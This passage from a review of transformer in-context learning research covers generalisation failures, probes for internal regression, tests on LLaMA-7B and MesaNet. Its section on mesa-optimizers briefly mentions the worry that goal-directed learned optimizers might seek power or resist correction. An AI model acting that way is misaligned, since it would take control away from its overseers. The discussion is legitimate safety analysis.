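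Naim, Bolte and Asher (2025), in *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning*, examined the scale of the targets more closely. They trained 12-layer transformers on polynomials of a single variable, with inputs and coefficients between −1 and 1, and then widened the range of the coefficients to between −s and s. For straight lines, the squared error was as follows:

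| s | Transformer | Always answering zero |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000009 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 0.62 | 4.0 |
| 5 | 4.29 | 11.1 |
| 10 | 27.06 | 44.4 |

The last column follows from the distributions, which give an average squared output of 4s²/9. Least squares remains exact throughout. By s = 10, the transformer's error is about 60% of what it would be if it always answered zero. Higher-degree polynomials gave a similar pattern. When the researchers multiplied every output in the prompt by the same factor, the predictions grew by much less than that factor.

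Naim and colleagues identify two causes in the architecture. The final layer normalization puts a fixed limit on the size of any prediction. Attention also concentrates on fewer examples as the query moves away from the training range, until the first layer effectively uses about two positions on average. Neither cause fully explains the failure. A network trained without the final normalization had an error of 35.98 at s = 10, and networks with flatter attention still failed. Rescaling each prompt's outputs to a standard size and scaling the prediction back afterwards did not solve the problem either.

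### Unfamiliar directions and small shifts

Hill, Eyre and Creager (2025), in *Transformers Don't In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression*, kept the scale the same and changed the directions of the inputs. The inputs had 20 dimensions, but during training they all lay in the same randomly chosen 10-dimensional subspace. The transformer did well on new problems in that subspace and badly on problems in the 10 directions at right angles to it, whereas OLS treats both sets of directions alike. The transformer's errors on mixed inputs also differed from those of OLS applied only to the familiar part of each input, so it was not simply ignoring the unfamiliar part. Restricting the coefficients instead of the inputs gave very similar results.

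On familiar prompts, the final hidden states varied mainly along two fixed directions. Hill and colleagues used this pattern to define a range that should contain 95% of familiar prompts. About 94% of new familiar prompts fell inside it, but only 19% of unfamiliar ones did. Prompts that fitted the pattern better also had lower errors.

The network's failure on directions absent from its training shows that it had not learned a general routine that would work in any direction. The failure is unsurprising, since nothing in training required the network to handle those directions.

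Hill and colleagues also claim that transformers do not emulate ordinary least squares (OLS) even on familiar data. They find that OLS has an error several orders of magnitude lower than the transformer's once the examples outnumber the dimensions. This is compatible with Akyürek and colleagues' results, because OLS has no error on such problems apart from rounding, so even a very small transformer error is many times larger.

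Gatmiry, Saunshi and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Depth and Looping for In-Context Learning*, show mathematically why depth might make networks fragile. They study simplified attention without softmax, on problems where the variance of the inputs differs between directions by a factor of up to κ. Handling all such problems requires a number of layers that grows at least as fast as log κ, a rate that Fu and colleagues' Newton construction achieves. But for some training distributions, a deep network can have zero training error and still have substantial error on an almost identical test distribution. The change in distribution needed to cause this error shrinks roughly as 9⁻ᴸ for L layers, which is about four parts in a trillion for 12 layers.

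Looped transformers, which apply one layer repeatedly, avoid this weakness. Gatmiry and colleagues prove that if the training data include enough problems with high variance, the best looped network also works on most other distributions over the same range of problems. Like a textbook algorithm, a looped transformer repeats one rule at every step. An ordinary transformer can learn a different rule for each layer and tune the whole sequence to its training data.

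### Why the results disagree

Other experiments found more robustness. Garg and colleagues' network handled noisy outputs and queries from a different region than the examples. Von Oswald and colleagues' one-layer networks still behaved like gradient descent on larger inputs, where both became less accurate.

The kind of shift explains part of the disagreement. Hill and colleagues suggest that Garg and colleagues' test succeeded because it changed how the query related to the examples within a prompt, not how the test data related to the training data. The network had seen inputs from every region during training, but not in that combination.

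The architecture probably explains von Oswald and colleagues' result. Their single layer has no softmax or final normalization, and its prediction is by design proportional to the outputs in the prompt. It therefore cannot fail when the targets grow, and it can do little except take a gradient step. The deep softmax networks in the later tests can fit their training data in many more ways.

The training data differ as well. In their main experiments, Naim et al. trained on coefficients no larger than 1, so doubling the range produces functions unlike those in training. Akyürek et al. and Garg et al. used normal distributions, which cover every direction and occasionally produce large values. This can be only part of the explanation, because when Naim et al. widened the training range, the size of the errors changed but the pattern of failure remained.

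Finally, the researchers apply different standards of accuracy. A statistician with few or noisy examples would consider a normalized difference of 0.01 a close match, because OLS itself is often far from the true function in that setting. Liu and colleagues have engineering simulations in mind, so they count even an error a million times smaller as a failure.

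## Is there a learned optimizer inside the network?

Even if a network's predictions match those of a regression algorithm, they cannot show how the network computes them. In the last experiments of *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, Akyürek and colleagues therefore searched the hidden states of their trained transformers for two quantities that such an algorithm would need. One is the moment vector Xᵀy, the sum of the example inputs, each multiplied by its output. The other is the list of least-squares coefficients. In the running example, with input (1, 2) and output 3, the moment vector is (3, 6) and the coefficients are (0.6, 1.2).

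### What the probes found

To search for these quantities, the researchers froze a 16-layer transformer that they had trained on problems with four inputs. They then trained probes, which are small models that predict a chosen quantity from another network's hidden states. Each probe takes a weighted average of one layer's hidden states across the positions in the sequence and passes it to either a linear function or a small neural network with 512 hidden units. The averaging weights are the same for every prompt, so they show which positions the probe uses.

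The probes cannot read the moment vector or the coefficients with any accuracy at the input layer. The moment vector becomes readable at about layer 7 and the coefficients at about layer 12, the order in which a regression algorithm would compute them. The probes mostly read from the position of the latest output, so the network had apparently gathered information there from the earlier examples. Once the prompt contains four examples, the probes read about equally from all later output positions. This makes sense for the coefficients because four noise-free examples normally determine them, so further examples don't change them.

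The neural-network probes were more accurate than the linear ones. In the paper's constructions, every number has its own slot, where a linear probe could read it directly, so the trained network must store these quantities differently. The neural-network probes' higher accuracy may also partly reflect their own computation, since a sufficiently flexible probe can calculate a quantity from the values that determine it even if the network never does.

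Akyürek and colleagues used a control to test whether the probes were doing the computation themselves. They trained another transformer on problems in which every coefficient was always 1, then gave it ordinary problems with random coefficients. Probes of this network had much larger errors, so the probes cannot be doing all of the computation. But the control network could make perfect predictions in training by adding up the numbers in each input, so it did not need to keep track of the outputs. A stricter control would be a network that stores the examples without doing regression on them.

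The moment vector and the least-squares coefficients also do little to distinguish the candidate algorithms. The first gradient step from zero adds a multiple of the moment vector to the coefficients, and ridge regression and Newton's method both multiply that vector by a matrix. Gradient descent and Newton's method both converge to the least-squares coefficients if they run for long enough. Evidence for a particular algorithm would have to come from something the others do not compute, such as the partly trained coefficients after each gradient step.

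The network may also compute readable coefficients as a by-product that later layers ignore. Testing this requires changing the hidden states and observing the output. In the running example, an experimenter could edit a hidden state so that it encodes the coefficients (1, 1) instead of (0.6, 1.2). If the network uses the coefficients, its prediction for (2, 1) should rise from 2.4 to 3. If the prediction stays at 2.4, the network gets its answer in some other way. Akyürek and colleagues report no such test and call their evidence preliminary. The nonlinear encoding would make the edit harder, since adding a fixed vector to the hidden state may not change a coefficient by a predictable amount.

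### Do the results extend to language models?

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2024), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, distinguish two claims that readers often confuse. The weaker claim, which the constructions support, is that for a given task there are transformer weights that make in-context learning equivalent to gradient descent. The stronger claim is that this equivalence holds in any transformer trained on ordinary text, and for any well-defined task. Shen and colleagues find little support for the stronger claim and several reasons to doubt it.

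Akyürek and colleagues trained their networks specifically for in-context regression. Language models develop the ability to learn from examples through training on ordinary text, without being trained specifically for it, so in-context learning may work differently in them.

Shen and colleagues also compared the constructed weights with real ones. In a model the size of LLaMA-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters, von Oswald and colleagues' construction would need two of the matrices in each attention layer to be more than 99.99% zeros. LLaMA's matrices contain far fewer values near zero. This rules out a literal copy of the construction, but it doesn't rule out the same algorithm, because rotating all the hidden states of a linear-attention network and adjusting its weights to match would leave its predictions unchanged with hardly any zeros in its weights.

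A similar reply applies to Shen and colleagues' observation that the weights of GPT-J, another language model, changed steadily over one stretch of training while its ability to classify news articles from examples stayed about the same. They rightly conclude that a proof for one choice of weights is not enough, but many different weights can carry out the same algorithm.

Reordering the examples is a more direct test. Full-batch gradient descent averages the gradient over all the examples, so their order makes no difference. Shen and colleagues gave LLaMA-7B the same eight news-classification examples in ten different orders, and its output probabilities varied considerably.

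This counts more against von Oswald and colleagues' construction, which takes full-batch steps, than against Theorem 1 in Akyürek and colleagues' paper, where gradient descent uses one example at a time. Suppose we add a second example, with input (1, 0) and output 3, to the running example. Starting from zero with α = 0.05, gradient descent predicts 1.74 for (2, 1) if it processes the original example first and 1.68 if it processes the new one first. A full-batch step that sums both gradients predicts 1.8 in either order.

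Shen and colleagues acknowledge that Theorem 1 allows for sensitivity to the order of the examples. They therefore fine-tuned LLaMA on the examples with stochastic gradient descent and Adam, which are both order-sensitive, and found that in-context learning was still much more sensitive to order than either. The comparison is indirect, because fine-tuning adjusts LLaMA's own weights, while Theorem 1 concerns a small linear model inside the network. A small model trained for a single pass could be affected by order quite differently. In-context learning's order sensitivity is also a problem for the ridge regression construction, which gives the same answer in any order apart from rounding errors.

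In their main experiment, Shen and colleagues compared in-context learning with fine-tuning on the same one to eight examples, using four text-classification datasets. Besides accuracy, they measured how much the two methods agreed on the ten most likely next tokens (words or parts of words). Two in-context runs with the examples in different orders agreed with each other more than either agreed with a fine-tuned model. In-context learning was also usually more accurate. Fine-tuning on eight examples gave the following accuracies, which rose substantially with 512 examples:

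| Dataset | 8 examples | 512 examples |
|---|---|---|
| AGNews (news topics) | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| CB (textual inference) | 0.39 | 0.72 |
| SST-2 (film-review sentiment) | 0.49 | 0.75 |
| RTE (textual inference) | 0.36 | 0.65 |

Shen and colleagues suggest that LLaMA may use the examples to identify the task and then apply what it learned in pretraining. That would explain how a few examples can achieve what otherwise takes hundreds.

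These results are good evidence that in-context learning in LLaMA-7B is not equivalent to fine-tuning the whole model, but weaker evidence against gradient descent on a small internal model. Shen and colleagues tested that idea by fine-tuning only one matrix, in either a middle or a deep layer, and again found a clear gap between fine-tuning and in-context learning. In Theorem 1, the small model's starting coefficients are part of the transformer's weights, so updating the right weights should have the same effect as supplying the examples. But nobody knows which of LLaMA's weights, if any, contain such coefficients, and the researchers could not test every possibility. They conclude that the equivalence "remains an open hypothesis". Their experiments also cover only LLaMA-7B and some older GPT models, and later models may behave differently.

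### Does fitting a line count as optimization?

Even in the regression networks, it is debatable whether the learned procedure is an optimizer. Akyürek and colleagues describe their work as meta-learning, in which an outer training process produces an inner learning procedure. The claim that trained transformers become mesa-optimizers comes from von Oswald and colleagues. Hubinger and colleagues' definition requires both internal search and an explicitly represented objective.

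Gradient descent fits the search condition fairly well, since it moves from one set of coefficients to another in a direction determined by the error. If this didn't count as search, it would be hard to call ordinary neural-network training optimization. A single gradient step from a fixed starting point is a borderline case, because it amounts to evaluating one formula.

Closed-form ridge regression calculates the best coefficients directly, without searching among alternatives, much as the quadratic formula gives the roots of an equation. The version in Theorem 2, which processes one example at a time, produces a series of solutions, but each is the exact answer for the examples so far. Newton's method is harder to classify because it improves its answer step by step, but does so by refining an estimate of a matrix inverse, without scoring candidate answers.

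The trained networks' predictions closely match those of least squares and ridge regression, but this does not show whether the networks contain a learned optimizer. A search and a direct calculation could produce the same predictions, and only the search would meet the definition. Telling them apart requires knowing the networks' internal steps, which the probes do not reveal.

The condition about an explicit objective caused more disagreement. Some AI safety researchers object that von Oswald and colleagues' layer doesn't represent an objective. A general-purpose optimizer can take any objective, work out its gradient and follow it. The layer computes one fixed function, which happens to be the gradient of the squared error. In the running example, a gradient step on the squared error adds (0.3, 0.6) to the coefficients, whereas a step with the same α on the absolute error would add (0.05,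 0.1). Nothing in the prompt can make the layer switch to the absolute error. The critics add that without some such requirement, every program would count as an optimizer, because any program maximizes some function, namely one that is highest when the program does what it does.

Defenders of the label reply that the network does run a recognized optimization algorithm on a recognized objective, much like the outer loop that trained it. Some accept that an optimizer should be able to take on a new objective but question what counts as doing so. A network might switch between three measures of error depending on the prompt, or an engineer might be able to give it a different objective by changing a single weight. It is unclear how much of the network an engineer could change before it became a new optimizer instead of the old one with a new objective. There may be no sharp boundary, as with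 the word "agent".

In the noise experiments, the best-fitting ridge penalty rises with the noise, which might be an example of an adjustable objective. Akyürek and colleagues do not specify whether they trained a separate network for each noise level. If they did, training fixed the penalty in each network's weights, but a single network handling every level must have inferred it from the examples in the prompt.

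Separate networks are much more likely than one network that infers the penalty, because so few examples give little information about the noise. For instance, when the coefficients have a variance of 1, the average squared output is 8 without noise and 8.25 at the noise level where the best penalty is 1/4. Even a network that did infer the penalty would only be estimating how noisy the data are, and its goal would still be accurate prediction.

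How much this matters for safety is a separate question. Worries about mesa-optimizers mostly concern systems that choose actions for their effects on the world, because such systems might seek power or resist correction as a means to their goals. A procedure that fits coefficients to the numbers in a prompt does not choose actions in this way. Some argue in response that a system can be an optimizer without being dangerous, and that the result still weakens one argument against learned optimizers, that they are too inefficient or complicated for training to produce. The result does not show whether training would also favour optimizers with goals about the world.

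However, the evidence against this argument is limited. The clearest evidence comes from von Oswald and colleagues' single layers of linear attention, which could do little other than take a gradient step. To show that training favours optimizers, researchers would need to find one in a network that could have solved its task in many other ways.

### From regression to sequences

Von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues later moved closer to the way language models learn. In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (2023), they trained transformers to predict the next element of a sequence, with no separate inputs and outputs. The elements were lists of numbers from simulated systems, similar to physical ones, in which each state determines the next. In the simplest case, the next state is the current state multiplied by a fixed matrix.

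The researchers adopt Hubinger and colleagues' term and hypothesize that the network fits a small linear model Φ to the sequence so far by reducing

$$L_t(\Phi)=\sum_{t'=1}^{t-1}\tfrac12\,\lVert s_{t'+1}-\Phi s_{t'}\rVert^2$$

where s_t is the element at step t. Every pair of neighbouring elements thus serves as a training example, with the earlier element as the input and the later one as the output. For a layer to learn from such a pair, both elements have to be available at the same position. The hypothesis therefore predicts that early layers will copy each element to the position after it.

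The trained networks copied neighbouring elements in their first layer, as the theory predicted. From that layer's output at position 50, a linear probe could recover element 49 almost perfectly, but its error rose quickly for earlier elements. When the researchers hid part of each system's state, so that a good prediction required a longer history, the probe could recover elements 46 to 49. The network kept about as much of the past as it needed for the task. This result is more specific than Akyürek and colleagues' probing result, because the theory predicted in advance what the layer would store and how that would change with the task. But copying neighbouring elements would also help many other prediction methods.

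For the later layers, the theory moves away from plain gradient descent. Von Oswald and colleagues note that stacking one-step layers in an autoregressive network gives a biased method that should be slower than ordinary gradient descent. They propose an alternative in which successive layers approximate

$$\big(SS^\top+\tfrac1\lambda I\big)^{-1}s_t$$

where S holds the earlier elements as columns. A single gradient step then gives the regularized least-squares prediction. The matrix inverse is the one in the ridge formula, with a penalty of 1/λ, so this "gradient-based" optimizer does most of its work by approximating the closed-form solution. The researchers report that their account holds across a range of synthetic tasks, and that the same mechanism lets the networks learn new tasks from examples in the prompt. These networks learned only to predict the next element, which answers part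 of Shen and colleagues' objection about training, although the data were still far simpler than text.

Von Oswald and colleagues also designed a new attention layer, the mesa-layer, which solves the least-squares problem exactly at every position. It uses the Sherman–Morrison formula, as Akyürek and colleagues' Theorem 2 does. Von Oswald and colleagues reason that if ordinary transformers approximate this computation over many layers, building it in should improve them. An improvement would be only weak evidence for the hypothesis, since an exact solver could also help a network that had worked in some other way.

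The original mesa-layer had to process a sequence one step at a time, which made training slow. *MesaNet* (von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues, 2025) replaced the Sherman–Morrison updates with the conjugate gradient method, an iterative solver that can handle many positions in parallel. The solver can stop once its error is small enough, so harder sequences get more steps. With zero steps, the layer reduces to a form of linear attention.

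The researchers trained MesaNets with up to one billion parameters on ordinary text. The models predicted text better than other recurrent networks of the same size, which read a sequence while keeping a fixed-size memory, and did better on tasks that require information from far back in the text. Transformers were still better at recalling specific details from the prompt, probably because they keep every earlier position available, while a MesaNet has to compress them. When the solver takes k steps, the layer needs roughly k times as much computation as simpler linear attention.

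MesaNet fits the definition's two conditions better than any of the trained transformers do. Its designers wrote down the objective, and its solver improves the answer step by step until it meets a stopping rule. But MesaNet's optimizer is not a mesa-optimizer, because the designers built it in and training did not produce it. Training determines how each layer turns the text into inputs and targets, and therefore which regression problem the solver works on.
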